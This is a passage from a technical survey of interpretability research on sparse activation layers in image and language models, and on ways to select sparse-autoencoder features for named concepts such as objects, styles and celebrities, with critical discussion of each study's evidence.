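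Automatic scores can also miss differences that matter for finding concepts. Shabalin and colleagues compared their autoencoders with ITDA, a method that uses actual activation vectors as its directions instead of learning them. ITDA generally reconstructed the activations better with the same number of directions. The two methods scored about equally when a language model described what their directions stood for and tested those descriptions against new images. But when Shabalin and colleagues looked at the examples themselves, ITDA's directions mostly stood for colours, textures and regions, while the autoencoder's features more often stood for things such as hats and faces.

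## Building sparse activation layers into the model

If an autoencoder has no feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, either the autoencoder missed the concept or the model never represented it as a distinct pattern. *TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is hard to tell which. Training another autoencoder may not help, because autoencoders with different random starting points learn partly different features.

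The alternative to using a sparse autoencoder is to train the generative model itself with sparse activation layers and inspect its neurons directly. This avoids reconstruction error, in which part of a concept could survive an edit. If no neuron represents the Golden Gate Bridge, the cause can't be a flaw in a separately trained autoencoder, but the model could still represent the bridge with a combination of neurons.

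The main drawback is that researchers have to train the model from scratch. They can't use this approach to explain an existing model such as Stable Diffusion or GPT-4, and most of the models they have trained this way are small.

### Sparse image generators

In *Inducing Sparse Coding and And-Or Grammar from Generator Network*, Xing, Zhu and Wu (2019) applied TopK to a generator network, which turns a vector of random numbers into an image in a single pass. Each layer of such a network produces a feature map, a grid with several channels at every position. A neuron is one channel at one position, and each channel adds its own fixed pattern wherever it is active. Xing, Zhu and Wu selected the K largest activations across all channels and positions in each feature map.

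The researchers trained a network with two convolutional layers on 5,000 photographs of faces. In the layer nearest the image, the channels learned patterns of eyes, noses, mouths and chins. In the layer above, the patterns began to combine these parts into whole faces. Without TopK, neither layer learned such recognisable patterns. The only evidence for this is a few pictures of the patterns.

In *Inducing Hierarchical Compositional Model by Sparsifying Generator Network*, Xing, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained a deeper network on 64 × 64-pixel images of faces, clothed people, cars and bedrooms. The first layer had 3,200 channels, and only eight could be active at each of its 16 positions. In the next three stages, each channel could be active at only a quarter of the positions, but the channels didn't compete with one another. A stage with 512 channels could therefore have an average of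 up to 128 active at each position, so only the first layer is nearly as sparse as a typical SAE.

The patterns again included parts of objects, such as car windows, headlights and tyres. In layers closer to the image, they resembled the edges and blobs of classical sparse coding. Xing and colleagues scored how well the patterns matched parts of the training images, with higher scores for closer matches. The average score with sparsity was 0.83 for faces and 0.72 for bedrooms, compared with 0.33 and 0.23 without it.

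A high score shows that a pattern looks like part of a real image. It doesn't show that the network needs that channel to generate an eye, or that the channel produces nothing else. Neither study tested either point by switching channels off. Faces are also an easy case, because the eyes were in nearly the same place in every photograph.

Sparsity doesn't seem to have made the images worse. On all four datasets, the sparse generator had a better FID, a standard measure of image quality, than seven older generators. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity, because the networks also differed in other ways. However, in *Improved Image Generation via Sparsity*, Ganz and Elad (2021) also obtained better images when they encouraged sparsity in selected layers of a generator.

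Nobody knows the correct set of units for drawing a face, so these studies can't show whether a sparse layer finds it. *SPARLING* (Gupta, Bastani and Solar-Lezama, 2023) used tasks for which the correct units are known, though its networks read images or sounds instead of generating them. In one task, the input was a noisy picture of digits arranged in a circle, and the network had to list the digits in order. All the information had to pass through a layer in which on average only 4.5 of every 100,000 activations could be non-zero.

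The sparse layer learned to mark the positions of the digits without being given them, using a separate channel for each digit. It located the concepts with more than 90% accuracy across the artificial tasks. Gupta and colleagues also proved that such a network must find the right concepts if its final answers are accurate enough and certain conditions hold. Among other things, the concepts must occupy small, separate areas and contain everything needed for the answer. A few objects on a plain background might come close to meeting these conditions, but an artistic style doesn't, because it covers the whole image and overlaps with every object in it.

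### SoLU, a softer form of sparsity

TopK sets most activations to exactly zero. Before their work on toy models, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried a gentler approach in language models. Their activation function, SoLU, multiplies each activation by its softmax, which is its exponential divided by the sum of all the exponentials:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Large activations suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A concept with its own neuron, as in (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged. A concept spread evenly over four neurons, as in (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. This should encourage the model to give each concept its own neuron.

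To test whether SoLU makes neurons easier to interpret, evaluators spent a minute or two looking at the texts that activated each neuron most strongly, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They called a neuron interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU increased the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In a model with 64 layers, the share rose only from 33% to 42%.

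On its own, SoLU made a model perform like one that was 30–50% smaller. Adding a normalisation step after SoLU restored the lost performance, but Elhage and colleagues suspect that it did so partly by reintroducing superposition. When SoLU shrinks a concept's activations because they are spread over many neurons, the normalisation can enlarge them again. The neurons then look easier to interpret, while other concepts remain hidden in small activations.

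Elhage's group also became more pessimistic about the test later. A neuron may respond to one concept when strongly active and to several others when weakly active, and the evaluators saw mostly the strong activations. The activations that TopK sets to zero cannot represent concepts, but several concepts can still share the neurons that remain active.

### TopK language models

Takahashi and colleagues applied an ordinary activation function, such as ReLU, and then TopK to the vector that each layer of a language model passes to the next. In the main experiments, TopK kept 64 of the vector's 1,024 or 2,048 entries. They trained models with 8, 16 and 24 layers on about 20 billion tokens of educational web text.

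The models start out dense, meaning that any number of neurons can be active, and become sparse gradually:

y = α f(x) + (1 − α) TopK(f(x))

The k largest activations are the same in both terms, so they never change. All the others are multiplied by α, which falls steadily from 1 to 0 during the first 20% of training. Makhzani and Frey similarly lowered k gradually.

The last two layers remain dense throughout, which improves the model's predictions. In an 8-layer model, keeping them dense reduced perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, from 19.40 to 16.13. A perplexity of 16 corresponds to choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. However, any concept the model represents only in these layers is as hard to find as in an ordinary model.

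To measure how selective a neuron is, Takahashi and colleagues calculated its average activation for each token in the vocabulary and scaled these averages to add up to 1. If p_d is the resulting share for token d, the neuron's token entropy is

H = −Σ p_d log p_d.

A neuron that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0. The average entropy was about 9.4 in the earliest layers of the dense 24-layer model and between 6 and 7 in the sparse layers of the TopK models. With natural logarithms, 9.4 is equivalent to an even spread over about 12,000 tokens, and 6 to 7 to an even spread over about 400 to 1,100. The neurons in the sparse layers are much more selective, but most still respond to far more than one token.

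Those hundreds of tokens could all belong to one concept or to many. A second measure, semantic entropy, is meant to distinguish these cases. It measures how widely similarity in meaning varies among the tokens that activate a neuron most. Semantic entropy also fell, from about 4.3 to between 3.0 and 3.7. But it is low whenever the similarities are nearly equal, even if they are all small, so a neuron that responds to unrelated words could also have a low score.

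Steering gives more direct evidence. Takahashi and colleagues chose neurons with low semantic entropy, labelled them by hand, and added a constant to one neuron's activation at every token while the model continued "Once upon a time". Steering the "science" neuron made the model write about scientists. Steering the "number" neuron produced mostly a string of number words, and steering the "work" neuron produced mentions of a power plant and an engine, followed by increasingly garbled text. These neurons clearly influence the output, but the paper shows only one continuation for each and doesn't measure how often steering succeeds or what else it changes.

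A more distinctive advantage is that researchers don't have to match features across layers and training stages, as they do with separate autoencoders. Neuron 894, for example, is the same entry of the vector in every layer and throughout training. For roughly the first 1,000 training steps, it responded selectively to the word "work" only in the lower layers, but later it did so in nearly all layers.

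### The cost in performance

Takahashi and colleagues' results for the 24-layer models don't support their claim that the accuracy of their models stays "largely on par" with that of dense models. In the table, ARC-Easy tests models on school science questions, HellaSwag on choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, and LAMBADA on predicting the last word of a passage.

| Width | Model | Perplexity | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
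|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | dense | 11.76 | 56.27% | 32.11% | 31.61% |
| 1,024 | TopK | 14.96 | 30.51% | 25.95% | 33.32% |
| 2,048 | dense | 9.33 | 64.06% | 37.49% | 38.81% |
| 2,048 | TopK | 11.63 | 32.62% | 27.90% | 35.11% |

Guessing would give about 25% on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, so the narrower TopK model has lost most of its ability on the first and nearly all on the second. Its perplexity is slightly worse than the 14.67 of a dense model with only 8 layers. Doubling the width brings perplexity back to about the level of the narrower dense model, but accuracy on ARC-Easy remains far lower. The claim is closest to true for LAMBADA, where the narrower TopK model does a little better than the dense one.

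Allowing more neurons to be active doesn't help much. In an 8-layer model of width 1,024, raising k from 64 to 512 only reduced perplexity from 16.13 to 15.81, compared with 14.67 for the dense model. Some of the damage may therefore come from passing the vector between layers through an activation function at all. (The accuracies reported for these variants are unreliable. Those for k = 8 are identical to those for k = 64, and those for k = 128 are identical to the dense model's.)

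### The Sparse Transformer

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, left the vector between layers alone and applied TopK inside each layer's feed-forward network:

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

The main model has five layers, each with 8,192 neurons, of which at most eight can be active for any token. Each neuron has a row of V_in, which determines what activates it, and a column of V_out, which is the vector it adds when active. The layer's output is therefore exactly a sum of at most eight vectors from a list of 8,192, whereas an SAE only approximates a layer's output with such a sum.

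The model was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. To test how easy its neurons are to interpret, Korznikov and colleagues picked 100 at random and had GPT-4o mini describe each one based on the texts that activated it most. GPT-4o mini then had to use only that description to tell ten texts that activated the neuron from ten that didn't, a task on which random guessing would score 0.5.

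| Model | Neurons per layer | Active at once | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| dense, equal loss | 1,024 | no limit | 0.605 |
| dense, equal width | 8,192 | no limit | 0.667 |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

The comparison at equal width shows that the improvement comes mostly from sparsity rather than from having more neurons. The test gave more weight to strong activations, so it shares some of the SoLU test's weakness, but it also included texts that did not activate the neuron.

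A neuron that is easy to describe may not match a concept that people would search for. Some neurons respond to fairly natural concepts, such as loud noises or the lesson at the end of a story. Others are much narrower, such as one that is active on the word "from" in phrases like "tired from playing", and another that is active on "listen" when a character does not listen. The concept of tiredness may well be divided among several neurons like the one for "from".

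To find out how much performance sparsity costs, Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and values of K. If M is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256, the loss on new text was approximately

L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015).

According to this formula, cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times as wide offsets the increase. Matching a dense model takes more width than this, as the main model needs eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense model with the same loss. Widening the layers also works less well at extreme sparsity. With K = 8, 3.5% of the neurons were dead at a width of 8,192, and 22.9% at twice that width. All 35 models were small and trained on the same stories, so the formula may not hold for larger models or more varied text.

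Korznikov and colleagues also looked for the neurons behind individual predictions. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 98%. This probability stayed at about 95% of its original value when they switched off all but 11 neurons, and fell to about 20% of that value when they switched off only those 11. Reversing a "hunger" neuron and amplifying it fivefold made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs, such as "spin", more likely.

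For 15 of the 16 prompts tested, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to preserve at least 95% of the prediction's original probability, and the median was 12. But a set of neurons can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary. For a sentence about a girl brushing her hair, three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", but switching them off still left the probability at about 90% of its original value. Other neurons evidently supported the same prediction, so even in a very sparse model, removing the first neurons found for a concept may not remove the concept.

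### Testing autoencoders against known neurons

The vectors that make up each layer's output in the Sparse Transformer are known, so researchers can also use the model to test whether an SAE finds them. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE with 8,192 features and k = 8 on the output of the third of the model's five layers. These settings match the layer exactly, so a perfect solution exists in which the decoder directions are the columns of V_out.

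They compared the SAE with a transcoder, a method that *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes as a wide, sparse approximation of a feed-forward network. An SAE receives the layer's output y and tries to reproduce it. A transcoder receives the layer's input x and tries to predict y:

ŷ = W_out TopK(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

It therefore has to learn what the layer does as well as what its outputs look like. For each real neuron, Korznikov and colleagues took the vector it adds to the output and found the most similar direction in the SAE and in the transcoder. They then averaged the cosine similarities over all the neurons. The table gives the results for several versions of each method, averaged over three random seeds. (Matryoshka training makes smaller subsets of the features reconstruct the activations on their own.)

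| Version | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 4 | 0.378 | 0.661 |
| TopK, k = 8 | 0.464 | 0.709 |
| TopK, k = 16 | 0.469 | 0.720 |
| BatchTopK, k = 8 | 0.411 | 0.701 |
| Matryoshka, k = 8 | 0.365 | 0.559 |

In the main experiment, the SAE scored 0.465 and the transcoder 0.709. If every match were equally good, these would be angles of about 62° and 45° from the true vectors. With 8,192 random directions in this 256-dimensional space, the best match would have a similarity of about 0.24, so the SAE did better than random directions would. But its score was far below the 0.90 that Bal required to count a concept as recovered. The SAE's normalised reconstruction error was only 0.038, so, as in Bal's toy network, good reconstruction did not guarantee the right directions.

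These averages could hide large differences between neurons, because an SAE that recovered some neurons almost perfectly and missed the others would get a similar score. Neurons that rarely activate are probably the hardest to recover, as with rare concepts in image models, and each counts as much in the average as a neuron that activates often.

The test may also favour the transcoder, because the correct answer is a set of feed-forward neurons and a transcoder is a wide feed-forward network. Korznikov and colleagues reply that the transcoder still did better than the SAE when its sparsity rule differed from the model's, as in most rows of the table. Even so, the result doesn't show how much a transcoder would improve on an SAE in a cross-attention block, where most of the image studies look for concepts. The SAE's low score is more worrying for those studies, since the test conditions were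 close to ideal for an SAE.

### Compressing the sparse layer

The Sparse Transformer also lets researchers test superposition outside toy networks. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer, which has 8,192. Each sparse neuron was represented mainly by about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron mainly represented about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined patterns involving body parts, verbs after "they", words after "together" and expressions of time.

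Sparse neurons that were often active together tended to share more dense neurons than those that were rarely active together. If the same is true of ordinary models, related concepts will be harder to separate than unrelated ones. The experiment shows that compression can produce superposition. But because the dense layer was trained specifically to imitate a sparse one, the experiment can't show that an ordinary model is also a compressed version of a sparse model.

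### Making the weights sparse

Another option is to limit the connections between neurons. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models on Python code with as few as one in 1,000 weights nonzero, though about a quarter of the activations could still be nonzero. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept across many others. On 20 simple tasks, the parts of the model needed for a task had about one sixteenth as many connections as in a dense model with similar loss. For example, the model uses two neurons and an attention head to close a string with the right quotation mark. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has appeared, the other distinguishes single from double, and the attention head copies this information to the end of the string.

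This shows how concepts are used as well as where they are represented. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained one by one. But Gao and colleagues found concepts spread over several neurons that also did other things, especially in more complex tasks. The weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

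To apply the method to existing models, researchers trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one, with small networks called bridges to translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's activation for "double quote" to resemble the one for "single quote" and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder, so it is again unclear how accurately the translation represents the original model.

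## Selecting the features for a named concept

A trained autoencoder has thousands of numbered but unnamed features. Researchers can start from a feature, such as feature 500, and look for the concept it represents. They can also start from a concept and look for its features, for example to remove dogs from a model's images. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, separates these two tasks and notes that much of the earlier work does only the first, naming features.

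Most methods select the features for a concept by comparing how active each feature is on images with and without the concept. They don't rely on feature names, because a search for "dog" would miss features named "floppy ears" or "wet nose", and a feature named "dog" may be active for only a few breeds.

Xu and colleagues use a text search instead, which needs no images of the concept. For each feature, they take the 64 images in which it is most active and cut out the patch from each image where its activation peaks. SigLIP 2, a model that represents images and texts as vectors in the same space, turns each patch into a vector. The average of these vectors, weighted by activation, represents the feature. Given a text such as "red dress", the method picks the feature whose average vector is closest to the text's vector. It always picks one feature, even if the concept is spread over several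 features or the autoencoder has none for it.

### The SAeUron score

Cywiński and Deja rank features by how much more of the total activation they account for when the concept is present. Let m_i be the average activation of feature i on images with the concept, and m′_i its average on images without it. With n features, the score is

score_i = m_i / (m₁ + … + m_n) − m′_i / (m′₁ + … + m′_n).

Suppose an autoencoder has only three features, and the concept is "dog":

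| Feature | Average with dogs | Share with dogs | Average without dogs | Share without dogs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| B | 3 | 0.30 | 3.5 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| C | 1 | 0.10 | 6 | 0.60 | −0.50 |

Feature A is the obvious choice. Feature B is quite active on images of dogs, but it is just as active on other images, so it may represent something like lighting. Feature C is mostly active on images without dogs.

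To calculate the averages, Cywiński and Deja generated images from 80 prompts for each object and 20 for each style. They used the same 20 prompts for every style, so the styles could be compared on the same subjects, such as a cat in a superhero cape or a bear in armour. They repeated the calculation at each of 100 denoising steps. Nearly all the scores were close to zero, and only a tiny fraction of the features had high scores. High scores were more common early in denoising than later.

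A high score doesn't guarantee that a feature is specific to the concept. A general feature whose share rises from 30% to 40% scores 0.10, while a feature that is active only on dogs but accounts for 5% of the activation scores 0.05. The score also depends on the other features. If a feature's average is 3 in both sets of images, but the total is 10 with dogs and 20 without, it scores 0.15 even though dogs don't affect it.

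### How many features to keep

Features that are active almost everywhere are the most likely to score high for the wrong reason, because a small relative change in a large share is still a large absolute change. Cywiński and Deja therefore exclude the most frequently active 1% of features, about 205 of the 20,480 in their autoencoders. They also exclude dead features. The 1% filter might discard a useful feature if the concept is very common, as people are in ordinary photographs.

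The researchers then kept a fixed number of the highest-scoring features. One feature was enough for every style. For objects, they tested different combinations of feature count and removal strength on validation images, and settled on one feature for cats, two for dogs, and 30 each for trees and waterfalls. The median for the 20 objects was 20 features.

These numbers are a poor estimate of how many features represent an object. They are the settings that worked best for removal, and some of the 30 features for waterfalls may contribute very little. But the method selects features again at each denoising step, so the total could exceed 30 over the whole process.

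According to Baker, the code that Cywiński and Deja released works slightly differently. It keeps the features that score above a very high percentile, so how many it keeps depends on the width of the autoencoder. When Baker applied it to an autoencoder with 5,120 features, each of the three percentiles in the code left only one feature.

### Excluding features that other concepts use

Subtracting an average penalises a feature for being active on other concepts, but a strong enough response to the target can outweigh the penalty. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (Tian, Nan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a stricter method, Interpret then Deactivate, which rules out any feature that is active on even one ordinary concept.

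The method works on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, with an autoencoder of 524,288 features. A name such as "Bill Clinton" consists of several tokens, so the method takes each feature's highest activation on any of them. The features with the highest values form the target concept's feature set. The method then builds a feature set in the same way for every concept in a "retain set" of ordinary concepts, and removes all of those features from the target's set. For example, if "nudity" has features 1, 2 and 3, and "person" has features 2 and 4, only 1 and 3 remain for "nudity". Tian and colleagues use this pair as an example because both concepts involve the human body, and switching off their shared features could damage all images of people.

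The result depends on what is in the retain set. To remove 50 celebrities, Tian and colleagues used a retain set of 100 other celebrities and 1,000 captions of everyday photographs. A feature that is active on an ordinary concept outside this set can slip through, as can one that is active on a retained concept but not strongly enough to be in its feature set. A larger retain set reduces this risk, but it also leaves fewer features for the target, and perhaps none. (The rule also makes any later comparison with the retained concepts look clean, since it has already deleted the shared features.)

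Tian and colleagues added a second safeguard. Their method changes the selected features, reconstructs the text encoder's activations, and compares the result with the original. If the difference is small, it uses the original activations, on the assumption that the prompt doesn't mention the target. With this check in place, a face-recognition program no longer recognised any of the 50 celebrities but still recognised 89% of the 100 others. On 10,000 prompts from real users, none used to train the autoencoder, the images also changed less than with any of the six rival methods.

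However, these results are only indirect evidence that the selected features are specific. The images of the 100 other celebrities didn't differ at all from the original model's on the measure Tian and colleagues used, as one would expect if the method had left those prompts alone. That would require the features to stay below the threshold on those prompts, but they could still be weakly active.

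### Sparse probing

Scoring features one at a time ignores how they work together. Suppose features A and B are both active on dogs' heads, and feature C is active on their bodies but scores slightly lower. A method that keeps the two highest-scoring features would choose A and B, although A and C together cover more of the dog.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues choose units as a group. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a concept is present. A k-sparse probe may use at most k units, so the best one identifies the k units that together best predict the concept. Gurnee and colleagues applied this method to the neurons of seven language models and over 100 properties of text, such as its language or the occupation of the person it mentions. The method also works for autoencoder features.

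Trying every group is impossible because an autoencoder with 5,120 features has about 3 × 10¹⁶ groups of five. Gurnee and colleagues offer two solutions. Adaptive thresholding trains a probe on many units, keeps those with the largest weights, trains a new probe on these, and repeats until only a few are left. Optimal sparse probing uses an optimisation algorithm that can prove it has found the best group, but is practical only for small k. To save time, both start from the units whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the property.

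The limit on k also makes the result easier to interpret. A probe with access to thousands of units can predict accurately by combining many weak correlations, even if no single unit represents the concept, whereas a probe limited to one or two units is much less able to do this.

A probe's tendency to select small groups can be a drawback for removing a concept, though, because a set that works well for recognising the concept may be too small for removing it, as with the three "mirror" neurons in the Sparse Transformer. In the example above, the probe may leave out B because B adds nothing to what A already provides. If someone then switches off A and C, B can still produce a dog's head.

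### ESSI

Choosing the number of features by trial and error, as Cywiński and Deja do for objects, requires generating many images. Baker's ESSI (November 2026) combines Cywiński and Deja's score with a probe to avoid this. It uses SDXL Turbo and the autoencoders that Surkov and colleagues trained on it.

For each object, Baker generates 25 images from prompts such as "a dog in the jungle". A segmentation model, SAM 3, outlines the dog, and each patch counts as "dog" if more than half of its pixels lie inside the outline. To keep the background from affecting the ranking, ESSI calculates the SAeUron score from object patches only, comparing the dog patches with those of the other objects.

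The next step is to decide how many of the top features to keep. Baker trains a probe on all the features to distinguish the dog from the background in the same images, and measures its accuracy on images he set aside. ESSI then uses a binary search to find the smallest number of top-ranked features, up to 64, with which a probe reaches 95% of that accuracy. If the full probe is right 96% of the time, the target is 91.2%. The search might try 32 features first, then 16 if those were enough or 48 if they weren't, so it needs about six probes instead of 64. The search assumes that adding features never makes the probe worse.

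The accuracy target may be too easy to reach for small objects. If the dog takes up 10% of the patches, a probe that always predicts "background" is right 90% of the time. If the full probe reaches 94%, the target would be 89.3%, and a probe using a single useless feature could meet it. A measure that gives equal weight to dog and background patches would avoid this.

The table gives Baker's count of the arithmetic operations needed to select the features for one concept. It includes CASL, which trains an additional mapping from the features to the concept.

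| Method | Operations per concept |
|---|---|
| ESSI | 27.8 trillion |
| Adaptive thresholding | 27.8 trillion |
| Optimal sparse probing | 27.9 trillion |
| CASL | 56.3 quadrillion |
| SAeUron | 250 quadrillion |

ESSI needs about 9,000 times fewer operations than SAeUron, mainly because SAeUron has to generate images, not because its score is hard to compute. Baker's version of SAeUron tests eight numbers of features at seven removal strengths on 980 prompts, which requires 54,880 images for each concept. The two sparse probing methods need as few operations as ESSI, so the savings come from using probes instead of generated images.

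SAeUron's total also includes the search for the removal strength. ESSI can choose the strength with a probe, which takes almost no computation, but it removed objects more successfully when Baker chose the strength by generating images. This search takes another 30.6 quadrillion operations, which reduces ESSI's computational advantage over SAeUron from a factor of 9,000 to about eight. Even with this search, SAeUron's selection was better at removal.

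The methods sometimes agree on the features. For frogs, rabbits and waterfalls, ESSI, SAeUron and both sparse probing methods probably selected the same ones, because adding each method's features to other images gave results identical to three decimal places. For architecture, all four results differed. Some concepts seem to have a clear best set of features, while for others the selection depends on the method.

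### The choice of comparison images

All of these methods except the text search need examples without the concept, and the choice of those examples can matter as much as the formula. Suppose a model mostly generates dogs on grass. The table gives invented shares of total activation for three features and the resulting SAeUron scores with different comparison images.

| Feature | Share: dogs on grass | Share: cats indoors | Share: empty lawns | Score against cats | Score against lawns | Score against both |
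|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog's muzzle | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | **0.10** |
| animal's head | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | **0.15** | 0.075 |
| grass | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.20 | **0.18** | 0 | 0.09 |

The top-ranked feature for "dog" is the one for grass when the comparison images show cats indoors, and the one for any animal's head when they show empty lawns. The feature for a dog's muzzle ranks first only when the comparison set mixes cats and lawns, and even then by a small margin.

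Gurnee and colleagues describe the same problem for text. If researchers look for a "politician" neuron by comparing politicians' names with random words, they may find a neuron for people in general. If they compare politicians with other people, they may find one for anything political, including the names of parties. The comparison texts therefore need both other people and other political content.

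Even a large and varied set of comparison images may not exclude a feature shared with one similar concept, because that concept has little effect on the average. If the "animal's head" feature has a share of 0.15 for cats and zero for 18 other objects, its average share over all 19 is 0.008. It would score about 0.14 for dogs, almost the same as if it were never active on cats. In the first ten denoising steps, Cywiński and Deja's method selected the same feature for cats and dogs, and it was active on the heads of both. Tian and colleagues' rule doesn't average, so it would have excluded this feature if cats were in the retain set.

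ESSI ranks features by comparing dogs with other objects, but it sets the number of features using a probe that compares dogs with their background. An "animal's head" feature is very useful for telling a dog from a jungle, so the probe doesn't check whether the selected features distinguish dogs from cats.

With the text search, the wording of the query has a similar effect. "Red dress" may match a feature for dresses better than one for the colour red. Xu and colleagues therefore also tried subtracting the vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress" before searching, which eliminated a feature that mainly represented the dress. In a test with 1,000 edits, features chosen this way moved the edited part of the image, on average, further towards the requested look, but they were not consistently better at leaving the rest unchanged.

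### Heat maps and automatic descriptions

The quickest way to check the selected features is to look at where in an image they are active. Cywiński and Deja coloured each patch of an image according to a feature's activation there. Their butterfly features were active on butterflies in several styles and inactive on the background. Many object features were active on only part of the object, such as an animal's ears or paws.

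A feature for the "Bricks" style was active on the brick patterns in the background but not on the object in front of them. Cywiński and Deja see this as a sign of precision. But if the object was also drawn in the Bricks style, the feature missed part of the concept.

Cywiński and Deja also looked at how cat features activate on images of dogs, and dog features on images of cats, because heat maps of images that contain a concept can't show whether its features are also active on other images. This is a better test, since dogs are among the non-cat objects most likely to activate a cat feature. Apart from the shared head feature in the early steps, the features were either inactive or much weaker on the other animal.

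Looking at heat maps takes time, so Cywiński and Deja had GPT-4o describe some of the selected features. They gave it five images and copies with the active areas highlighted, and asked it to summarise the pattern in one sentence. GPT-4o described the rabbit features as responding to rabbits' faces and ears, and a tree feature as responding to branches.

These descriptions are plausible, but the test made it hard for GPT-4o to detect a bad feature. The images for a rabbit feature all showed rabbits, so they couldn't show whether the feature also responds to cats' faces. The instructions also allowed GPT-4o to ignore images that didn't fit the pattern, which are the most informative ones when a feature is polysemantic.

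Feature descriptions can also be imprecise, as Surkov and colleagues suspected theirs were. A useful check is to predict from the description where the feature will be active, then test the prediction on new images with and without the concept.

### The monosemanticity score

Numerical scores are easier to compare across thousands of features than descriptions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) score each feature by how similar the images that activate it are to one another. They trained their autoencoders on models that represent images as vectors, mainly CLIP, but the score also works for generators.

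A separate image model, DINOv2, first provides the similarity s_ab between every two images a and b. The feature's activations are then rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If u_a is the rescaled activation on image a, the monosemanticity score is the weighted average

MS = Σ u_a u_b s_ab / Σ u_a u_b,

where both sums run over all pairs of different images. (The printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead. But a feature that is active on only a few of the images could then never score close to 1, and many such features do, so the reported scores must be weighted averages.)

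Suppose two photographs of parrots have a similarity of 0.8, and a photograph of a phone has a similarity of 0.1 to each. A feature that is fully active on the parrots and nothing else scores 0.8. If it is also fully active on the phone, its score drops to (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3 ≈ 0.33.

Pach and colleagues tested whether people agree with the score by showing them the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two units and asking which set looked more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 such pairs, the majority choice matched the higher score 79% of the time. Agreement was above 90% for the largest score differences but about 56%, barely better than guessing, when the scores differed by less than 0.1. The score can therefore separate clearly good features from clearly bad ones, but it is not a reliable way to choose between features with similar scores.

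Pach and colleagues' main comparison uses the best unit in each layer, which makes autoencoders look better than they typically are. The table shows the scores for the last layer of CLIP, with a BatchTopK autoencoder.

| Units | Best score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's own neurons | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| SAE, same width | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| SAE, 4 times as wide | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| SAE, 16 times as wide | 0.85 | 0.16 |
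| SAE, 64 times as wide | 1.00 | 0.13 |

The average feature is much more focused than the average neuron, but it scores far below the best feature. Beyond a certain autoencoder width, the average score falls while the best score keeps rising. The perfect scores may come from features that are active on only a few images. If a feature is active on two images, its score is the similarity between them, which could be very high or very low by chance. The worst score also falls from 0.01 to −0.10 in wider autoencoders, which fits this explanation.

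The scores also depend on the model used to measure similarity. When Pach and colleagues used a version of CLIP instead of DINOv2, CLIP's own neurons scored 0.48 on average and the features of the autoencoder that was four times as wide scored 0.61. The features still scored higher, but a score of 0.5 would be excellent with DINOv2 and poor with CLIP.

The bigger limitation for checking a selection is that the score does not depend on the concept. A feature for parrots gets the same high score whether someone selected it for "parrot" or for "dog", and it can score highly while missing most parrots. A good feature for watercolour may well score poorly, because watercolours of dogs, towers and waterfalls have little else in common.

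### Testing whether the features identify the concept

Cywiński and Deja tested their selection more directly by trying to identify the object in an image from the selected features alone. They took the two highest-scoring features for each of the 20 objects, so 40 numbers described each image. To classify an image, they found the five other images with the most similar numbers and chose the most common object among them. They used activations from the run with the empty prompt, so the features could not reflect the object's name in the text.

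The 40 selected features identified the objects with high accuracy at most denoising steps. Forty random features, used as a control, did worse but still much better than the 5% expected from guessing. In a similar test for styles, one selected feature per style did about as well as all the features together.

The control shows that features selected by the score are more informative than random ones. But the success of the random features shows that a set of features can identify an object without being selected for it. Suppose one feature is active on dogs and cats, and another on dogs and horses. The image shows a dog if both are active, a cat if only the first is, and a horse if only the second is. Together they distinguish the three animals perfectly, although neither is specific to any of them. High accuracy in this test is therefore possible even when concepts share many features.

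Another weakness is that Cywiński and Deja used the same images to select the features and to test them. Some of the selected features may have scored well because of peculiarities of those images, so new images would provide a fairer test.

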